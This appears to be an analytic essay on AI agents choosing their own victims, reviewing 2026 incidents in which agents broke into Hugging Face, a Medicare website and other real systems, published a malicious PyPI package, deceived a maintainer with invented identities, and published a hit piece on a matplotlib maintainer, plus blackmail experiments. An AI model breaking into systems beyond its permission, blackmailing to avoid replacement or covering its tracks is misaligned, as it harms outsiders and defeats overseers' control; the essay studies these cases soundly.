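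Training may be partly responsible. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to one another through an official collaboration tool, and believes that the habit carried over to improvised channels. One of its researchers suggested something similar to Wijk and colleagues, but testing it was outside their remit. Several agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the grader for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was acting only to raise its own score.

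The same deference could also hold agents back. One agent had access to an email account through a system the group had broken into, and it considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. It dropped the idea when it received a veto. The veto carried the handle of 38148c, the agent that had found the exposed credentials and opened the first way into Hugging Face, so its objection to contacting a real person evidently did not extend to breaking into a company.

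A few agents refused to carry out some or all of the attack. One called it malicious and decided to stay away. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, saying this carried too much ethical risk. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that there was no user to report to. Others posted warnings on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

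This group behaviour complicates the idea that an agent selects its own target. An agent that reached the board on the afternoon of 11 July and took an assignment found the target already chosen. It would probably have attacked a different company if the other agents had been doing so that day. The agent chose to join, but the choice of Hugging Face is better attributed to the group, and it resulted from one agent's interest in a dataset, another's search for credentials and hundreds of decisions to join in. The case still belongs in the category, because no human chose the company. But it would be a mistake to blame a single agent, or to expect a different outcome if that agent had behaved well.

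### The victims and their roles

Hugging Face was the main victim, and the harm to it was opportunistic in Quinn's sense, because the agents used it for what they thought it held. Hugging Face's July disclosure reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The harm to its users was also opportunistic when agents took their data. In one instance, agents copied a private CyberGym file from a user's account.

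Other Hugging Face users became victims only because their exposed credentials helped agents get further. These users had been careless, but exposing a credential does not give others permission to use it.

On 9 July, an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run CyberGym. The agent took control of the application to look for a solution to its own task in an earlier agent's work there. It found nothing helpful, but the customer's system gave agents an internet-connected base outside OpenAI, which they went on to use in the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's own platform was not breached.

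By 28 July OpenAI had counted four accounts on four other services that agents had entered during the incident. One had served as a relay and staging point, which matches the Modal customer's account. The agents had found credentials online for another account, on a service that OpenAI does not name, and used it from 9 to 13 July to store files, stolen credentials and material for further attacks. Its owner had no evident connection with ExploitGym, and a list of people the test might affect would probably not have included them.

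The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, but this part of the incident falls outside the category because OpenAI was not a third party.

The remaining two accounts are harder to classify because agents only read their contents and did not use the accounts against Hugging Face. That was still a breach. Whether the agents had selected the two owners as targets depends on what the agents were looking for, which OpenAI's description does not explain.

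## Whether the agent knew its target was real

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged that the company was outside their task. In several other incidents from the summer of 2026, agents wrote that the systems and people they were attacking were part of the exercise. An agent may mistake a real outsider for part of the exercise. It may suspect that the outsider is real and continue anyway. Or it may recognise that the outsider is real and either stop or continue.

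An attack can count as self-selection whatever the agent believed about its target, but that belief affects what the agent has chosen. An agent that mistakenly thinks the target is not real has chosen only a system to break into. An agent that suspects the target is real has chosen to risk harming someone. Only an agent that recognises that the target belongs to an outsider and continues has chosen a victim in the everyday sense. The difference matters to criminal courts, which often ask what an offender knew. It also matters to engineers, because better information can correct a mistake but does little to stop an agent that disregards the information it already has.

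A third party is real and has not agreed to be acted on. An agent can correctly judge that its target is real but wrongly believe that the target has agreed.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security evaluations in which a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, the newer Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three were doing capture-the-flag exercises in the misconfigured environment that Irregular had built. Anthropic had incorrectly told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where to look for the flag.

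Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. It had trouble with its fictional target, found a real company of almost the same name online and attacked that instead. In all four runs it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model had taken about 1,800 actions against the fictional target before it found the company. It then downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.

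Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because it expected the fictional company's computers to install it. It noticed early that the registry looked genuine. It reasoned that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself otherwise. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and it took the computers' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Both the certificates and the date were genuine.

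The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 thought the automated scanners that installed the package were scripted actors in the exercise. One scanner belonged to a security company that the model had not known about when it published the package. The model selected the company as a target only afterwards, when it used credentials leaked by the scanner to enter the company's database.

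The internal research model lost its practice target partway through, because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model found the internet and ran a long series of tests to check whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, so it broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another competitor's practice machine. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

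In July, Anthropic largely accepted what the models had written about their situation. It described the incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than a failure of alignment, and was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this in a longer assessment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based solely on what they said they believed. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The assessment also described one more break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026.

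### What happened when the evidence changed

Much of the new evidence came from re-running the incidents. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the information it was given and checked whether it still took the harmful action. Another AI model simulated the outside world's responses, so no real people were at risk.

Proof that the company was real made little difference to Opus 4.7. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified re-runs, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and almost all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering. A message from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. So Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, but apparently assumed that the company had agreed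 to take part. This assumption was careless, as the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's systems, it conceded every time that no one had.

The internal research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after Anthropic's re-runs. When restarted from the moment it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always did when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real. The model evidently could back off when it knew a target was real, but it rarely worked that out unaided. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping at each step might still add up over a long run if the decisions are fairly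 independent, but it does not know whether they are.

An option to quit would probably have helped. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end the task after accidentally making its own practice machine unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. It then broke into an outsider's system that it took for part of the exercise. It considered that the system might be unrelated in only 1% of its reasoning passages, which makes this the clearest case of a mistaken agent, though Anthropic has studied it less than the others.

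Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way only 1% of the time. Its answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. When it published the package, it almost never did, although by then it had seen more signs of the real internet.

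Anthropic then strengthened the evidence that the target was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the target wasn't real, it should have attacked less often when it had more reason to doubt that. This is good reason to think that it suspected the target was real and went ahead anyway, rather than that it was simply mistaken.

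Mythos 5 did take some account of whether its target was real. In re-runs where Anthropic added a line stating that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have needed extremely strong evidence to stop but only weak evidence to continue. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

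Anthropic also used two tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity, and they gave some hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak because one tool can produce made-up explanations and the other only scores single words. Whether Mythos 5 knew its target was real may not have a clear answer. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning.

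### A fictional company with a real website

One of the models Irregular tested for OpenAI made what looks like the same error as Opus 4.7. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, "mistaking it to be part of the simulated environment". It also found and used credentials to operate the site.

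Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the names came to match. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a company name that they believed nobody was using, but they had missed a little-known domain. Models from several of Irregular's customers then attacked that domain. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose models reached outside systems from Irregular's environment.

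Because the fictional target in the instructions had the same name as a real company, a model could have confused the two, which makes these victims less clearly self-selected. But according to Irregular, the instructions also gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. A model could have used those addresses to tell the companies apart, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed at them. The exceptions usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and incidents of this kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations.

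OpenAI may be right that its model was mistaken, but its short account includes none of the model's reasoning. Anthropic described its own incidents similarly in July, but by September it had concluded that its models' reasoning was biased. Irregular holds that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was easy to break into. That is a fair point about the models' skill, but it does less to explain why they thought they were allowed to try.

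### The maintainer in AISI's exercise

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, during an exercise that compared two practice networks. AISI ran seven models on them in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI warns against counting these as 19 separate incidents, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

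In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there without properly checking whether the project was related to the exercise. The project belonged to a real developer who had no connection to the exercise.

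The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve its change. When an outside developer publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent claimed it was an honest mistake, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainers never approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI said that in several of its cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

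GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. In one, OpenAI says, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server in its own test environment reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. The second action was out of bounds, but it is hard to identify anyone the model targeted, so the 19 actions should not be counted as 19 selected victims.

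AISI attributes the agents' behavior partly to their persistence and the difficulty of the task. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. According to XenoSpectrum, these instructions put the network that the agent needed off limits, and Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. But AISI does not think that impossible tasks explain everything, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI also cites the open internet connection and the lack of any stated ban on using it against people. However, OpenAI says that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not.

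In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that the scenario was fictional. In October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* whether it was reasonable for Mythos 5 to conclude that the people it was deceiving were "personas". They found that the model often supported this conclusion with poor arguments. For instance, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file written for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same kind of file.

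Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long task, an agent periodically condenses its history into a summary that it then works from. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section stating that it must not attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

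This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt sentence deterred the same model. The position of the information may account for the difference. Anthropic's sentence was in the output the model had just read, and a fact there is harder to override than one in a long summary. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when the model read it immediately before acting, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since reading it.

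Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. A direct question prompts a model to consider whether the maintainer is real, which it may not do in the middle of a task, so a gap does not necessarily mean that the model held one belief and lied about it. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the attacks that the researchers examined.

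METR agreed to review Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. Neither review had been published by early December 2026. In October, METR published a different review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed an August report by Anthropic using that document alone. For now, the detailed evidence about what the models believed comes from the organisations that trained or tested them. Anthropic's second account is much more critical of its own models than its first, which counts somewhat in the company's favour.

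### Can a model in a supposed simulation choose a victim?

Someone could reply that a model that is told it is in a simulation has not chosen to target anyone. Suppose a foreman tells a demolition crew that a building is empty, and they knock it down with a squatter inside. The crew did not choose to hurt anybody, and most people would blame the foreman first. Anthropic made a similar argument in July. Evaluators deliberately make practice targets realistic, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that something has gone wrong, and a model in a capture-the-flag exercise has been told to attack.

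This is a good defence of the early Opus 4.6, and a fair defence of the internal research model for most of its run. It is weaker if the crew hears voices through the wall and decides they must be a recording, which is roughly what Mythos 5 did. Opus 4.7 did the equivalent of seeing the people inside and assuming they had agreed to be there. In both cases the false instructions help explain how the error began, but the models kept going despite evidence that they were mistaken.

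The defence fits AISI's incident less well. AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, and the maintainer was not on any network that the prompt had told them to attack. Mythos 5 itself supplied the idea that the maintainer was a simulated character.

If accepted in general, the excuse would also cover conduct far outside security tests. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, and that its models may therefore tend to conclude they are in one when they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 considered paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, noted that this was potentially financial misuse, and did it because the environment was "a sandbox anyway". The model was right that it was in a sandbox, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that some models say they are in a simulation even when doing real work for real users.

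Newer Claude models do better in tests, although it is not clear why. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution was out of scope. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to better training, while UK AISI cannot rule out that newer models behave well because they realise they are being tested. However, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulation more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

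Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it knows the simulation isn't real. This seems right, at least for models that have misjudged whether something was real. If an agent will attack anyone it believes to be fictional, a real person's safety depends on the agent recognising that they are real. Mythos 5 failed to recognise this about a maintainer who was answering its messages.

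## Targets chosen during ordinary work

Melanie Mitchell says that an AI system asked to hack will hack, and this describes much of what happened in the summer's security tests. If agents target third parties only because they were asked to hack, we would expect agents doing work unrelated to security not to target them.

On 23 September 2026, the research lab Transluce published evidence from Cable and colleagues that agents looking up facts had tried to break into three public data services. The same day, the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), reported at least four such incidents involving OpenAI's systems and wrote that OpenAI had confirmed them. One was a successful break-in at an Australian government service.

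### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI sets many such questions to teach models to find and interpret published information, and it expected the model to use published statistics.

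The agent had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Early on 19 June it turned to a public website with spending figures from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way past the public pages, ran commands on the server, and read internal files and source code. OpenAI says the agent was still looking for the original figure while it did this.

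Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach at a *Press conference* (2026) in New York. He said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, but investigators did not believe it had accessed any personal information. OpenAI also found no access to individual medical records. In its first notice to Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

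This case meets all four conditions for a self-selected target. The question was harmless, and OpenAI's description of it includes no instruction to target Services Australia. The agent went to the agency's site because it might hold the figure, and got in without permission. If the timeline is right, the agent also had no particular interest in Services Australia, since it moved on to Medicare after failing to get past the Institute's defences.

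The order of events is uncertain. Cable and colleagues date the attempts they found against the Institute to 20–21 June, after the Medicare break-in. Either the agent had tried the Institute earlier by another route, or more than one agent was seeking similar data.

OpenAI found the breach in mid-August while reviewing past runs. The company waited almost a month to tell Services Australia, and then used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. It delayed because it wanted to give the government a full account, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

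### Failed attempts on other public websites

The other known attempts to exploit security flaws during data retrieval appear to have failed. Cable and colleagues found some in the records of a web security service and, in a follow-up report a week later, described others from the records of a Portuguese web archive. Agents had been using the service and the archive to reach other sites indirectly.

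| Website | What the agents were looking for | Dates in 2026 | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | An answer to a web-search task | 25–26 May | A small number of attacks |
| Data USA, a site for US public statistics | An answer to a web-search task | 28 May | A small number of attacks |
| Library and Archives Canada | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 28 May and 9 June | 13 attacks among 899 requests |
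| US Department of Education | Figures on school counsellors and bullying | 17 June | One crude attack among more than 200,000 requests |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Health statistics | 20–21 June | A small number of attacks |

In the three cases from the first report, the agents attacked only after ordinary methods of getting the data had failed. Most of what they did was milder than hacking. They sent huge numbers of requests, used sites in ways the owners had not intended and sometimes broke explicit usage policies. Cable and colleagues found this milder behaviour on websites across the US government, from the White House to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but found no case in those records where an agent obtained anything non-public. The Department of Education said it had noticed no effect on its services.

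The Department of Education's case is a real counterpart to the restaurant booking. The agents were probably answering a benchmark question with instructions to use data from the department's website, and they turned that source into a target.

In some of the other Australian cases, it is harder to say that an agent breached anyone's rights, because the owner may have meant to publish the material. An agent researching crime in New South Wales used a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to every visitor's browser, and received configuration details and logs along with the website's data. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible. Fortune (2026) describes a case closer to a breach, in which agents collected digital keys that strangers had exposed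 online and used them to retrieve data from an FBI crime-statistics site. As at Hugging Face, the owners of the keys had not agreed to this.

Attribution is also more certain for some targets than others. Cable and colleagues tied the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those matched the benchmark question. Cable and colleagues saw similar tactics at the Canadian archive but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

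OpenAI says the Australian incidents happened during internal training and evaluation, and the Department of Education's visitors also appear to have been agents whose answers someone was grading. The agents were therefore working on ordinary subjects in an unusual setting. They were under pressure to produce an answer, and in the Medicare case at least, the model lacked the safeguards that a customer's agent would have. According to Information Age, OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, but nobody has published how many involved comparable questions or how many break-ins the review may have missed. The cases show that agents sometimes break into systems without any invitation to hack, but they provide almost no evidence of how often this happens.

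The behaviour may not be limited to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists benchmark runs in October in which MiniMax M3, GLM 5.2, Grok 4.5 and some earlier versions tried to get past a registration step and bot checks. The investigators did not establish that any of them succeeded, and evading a bot check is much less serious than running commands on a government server.

OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and serves its models stored copies of web pages instead. This should protect outsiders from agents in training. Customers' agents will still need the live web for tasks such as booking flights.

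### The matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent in everyday use attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. Maintainers decide which changes from outsiders go into a project. Shambaugh (2026) describes the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and several later posts.

An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, which ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, submitted a change meant to make part of matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib required a human to understand each contribution, and the maintainers had set this task aside for newcomers to the project. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published a blog post naming Shambaugh. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI contributors, speculated that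 the refusal came from insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. The agent also linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion and urged the project to judge the code and not the coder.

The project did not accept the change, and the agent later published an apology, but the original post had already spread. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side, even though the post got basic facts wrong. Undoing the effects of an accusation is much harder than replacing a stolen password, because it requires finding everyone who read it and correcting what they now believe.

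Shambaugh was an obstacle to the agent. Other maintainers had the authority to accept the change, so the agent did not strictly need Shambaugh's approval, and its code would have stayed under consideration if Shambaugh had not refused it. In Quinn's terms, this is closer to eliminative harm than anything at Hugging Face, where the agents wanted things they thought the company held.

It is less clear that the attack served the agent's goal, as the definition requires. A person who wrote such a post might be trying to force Shambaugh to change his mind, or might just be lashing out. The agent posted the link where the other maintainers would see it, with a demand about the code, which fits an attempt to apply pressure. However, Shambaugh had no record of the agent's reasoning, and the agent may simply have reproduced the way aggrieved programmers often write online. The case belongs in the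 category if the post was a way of getting the code accepted. If the post only imitated revenge, the agent still chose a victim by itself, but for no purpose connected with its task.

### What the operator had written

About a week later, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The operator called the project a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent had worked with little supervision, finding projects, submitting changes and blogging about its work, while the operator sent it short replies. The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and said that nobody had reviewed the post before it went up.

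The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, push back against people who tried to bully it, and "Don't stand down." It also included instructions, in cruder words, not to be obnoxious or leak private information.

Someone who read only this file and the task could not have predicted that the agent would target Shambaugh or any particular project, but might well have expected an argument. The file comes close to a rule for picking opponents, since an agent ordered not to back down will come into conflict with whoever refuses it. But a rude reply in the discussion would have satisfied those orders. The agent went considerably further by researching a volunteer's life and publishing a character study, and it seems to have chosen that step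 itself. The operator's wording probably made a hostile response more likely without determining its form.

The agent could also edit its own files, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had appeared or whether the agent had added them. If it had, those lines were not instructions from a human, though a careful operator would still have read the file from time to time.

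All of this depends on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious interest in denying responsibility. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the agent had written the post without direction, partly because it was active around the clock for 59 hours. The post appeared about eight hours into that period. The continuous activity rules out a human typing everything by hand, but the operator could still have sent a single message telling the agent to hit back. If so, this was misuse, and the agent did not choose the victim.

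### Blackmail in a simulated company

In simulations, researchers had already seen models target a person who stood in their way. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which models independently and intentionally choose harmful actions. Each of the 16 models tested, which came from several developers, played Alex, an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex was told to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that a new executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a model that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

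Most of the models threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic ran each one 100 times:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%.

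Anthropic then tested the two pressures on the models separately. In one condition, Alex still faced replacement, but by a better model with the same priorities. In another, the conflict of goals remained, but the emails made clear that nobody would replace Alex. Either pressure alone led some models to behave harmfully. In the control condition, which had neither pressure, no model misbehaved, even though the affair could still be exploited. The opportunity alone therefore did not explain the blackmail.

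These scenes fit the category only in part. Kyle works for the operator and was acting on its behalf, so it is doubtful that he counts as a third party, although his affair was a private matter. Anthropic compared the models to insider threats, employees who turn against their own company. Where the models faced replacement but no conflict of goals, blackmail did not obviously help the assigned work, which the replacement would have continued. It served to keep the model running, whereas an agent that breaks into a statistics site to finish its task has shown no interest in keeping itself running.

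Critics can fairly object that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic disclosed that it wrote the emails to suggest that colleagues had already failed to persuade Kyle, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors held the same views. It wanted a choice between harm and failure because this made the models easier to compare. It acknowledged that real agents usually have other options and that models preferred ethical ones when these were available. A rate of 96% in such a scenario therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. A model presented with an affair, a deadline and a convenient secret may also recognise the plot of a thriller and act accordingly. However, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, although such statements are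 imperfect evidence of what a model believes.

The objection that the experiments left agents no acceptable option has weakened since 2025. Anthropic had to remove those options deliberately in its experiments that year, but in 2026 developers did so by accident whenever they gave an agent an impossible task. In Shambaugh's case, the agent did have an acceptable option, since it could have taken its code to another project. When Anthropic ran its experiments, it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, a claim that would be hard to make now.

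Training has since made a large difference on tests of this kind. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike acting as an agent. It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score too, but not the results of separate audits, so a developer could not have told from the test alone which kind of training had changed the model more widely.

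Even the better kind of training may not affect how an agent behaves while it is looking for a spending figure. The blackmail scene includes a named person, a secret and a threat to write, so a model can hardly miss the moral question. The agent at the Medicare website was dealing with a server that would answer requests the agent was not supposed to make. It would have had to notice, in the middle of a search, that somebody owned the server and had not agreed to those requests. A near-zero score on fictional dilemmas does not establish that a model will notice this.

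## How this differs from misuse

People usually classify the risks of AI first by what humans intended, although a break-in looks much the same to its victim whether or not a human wanted it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the prevailing division between misuse, in which people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, in which an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. Its example of a typical accident is a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings.

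Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the division between misuse and accidents looks only at the last step before the harm, so they add structural causes, the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely. For example, an Uber test car killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars.

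An agent that selects its own target does not fit the definition of misuse, because no human wants the harm. It fits the definition of an accident, since nobody intended the behaviour, but it differs from a typical accident because the agent chose its target. The self-driving car hits whoever is in its way, whereas the agent that broke into the Medicare website picked it as a place that might hold a spending figure. The usual remedy for accidents is to make systems robust, so that they do not fail catastrophically when something unexpected happens. That remedy fits badly here, because an agent that finds a way round a login page has already handled something unexpected, and a more robust agent might do this more often. Structural causes may also have contributed, for instance if competition led developers to test in a hurry, but they can contribute to misuse and accidents too.

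Calling something an accident can also sound like an excuse. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk, one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm between accidents and misuse. In the same comments, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's use of the word seems reasonable, and it still lets us blame a developer for what its agents do.

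Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, use a finer scheme that codes risks by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the harm), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). The March 2026 version of their database contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and class 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. In each case, the rest are ambiguous or fall under both.

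In this scheme, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The definition does not specify whose goal or whose expectation counts. Getting into the Medicare server was an expected outcome of the agent's plan, but OpenAI had expected the agent to use published statistics. Two careful coders could therefore disagree about this case, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would apply their codes consistently. They also acknowledge that many risks arise from interactions between humans and AI systems, so assigning each risk to one or the other is a simplification.

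Even if the coders agreed on intent, their codes would not record who was targeted or who chose the target. An AI system that deliberately deceives its own user could get the same codes as one that breaks into a stranger's server. Timing does not separate these two kinds of case either, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, while the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was in everyday use.

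### Who chooses the victim and who wants the harm

These cases are easier to compare if we ask separately who chose the victim and who wanted the harm.

| Case | Who chose the victim | Who wanted the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | The attackers | The attackers |
| Break-ins at 14 companies, reported in June 2026 | Apparently the attacker, who left most other decisions to agents | The attacker |
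| Break-ins at over 100 companies' websites, autumn 2026 | Apparently software, using the attacker's criteria | The attacker |
| An agent's destruction of its own email set-up, 2026 | A stranger, though the agent suggested the method | Probably nobody |
| The Medicare website, 2026 | The agent | Nobody |

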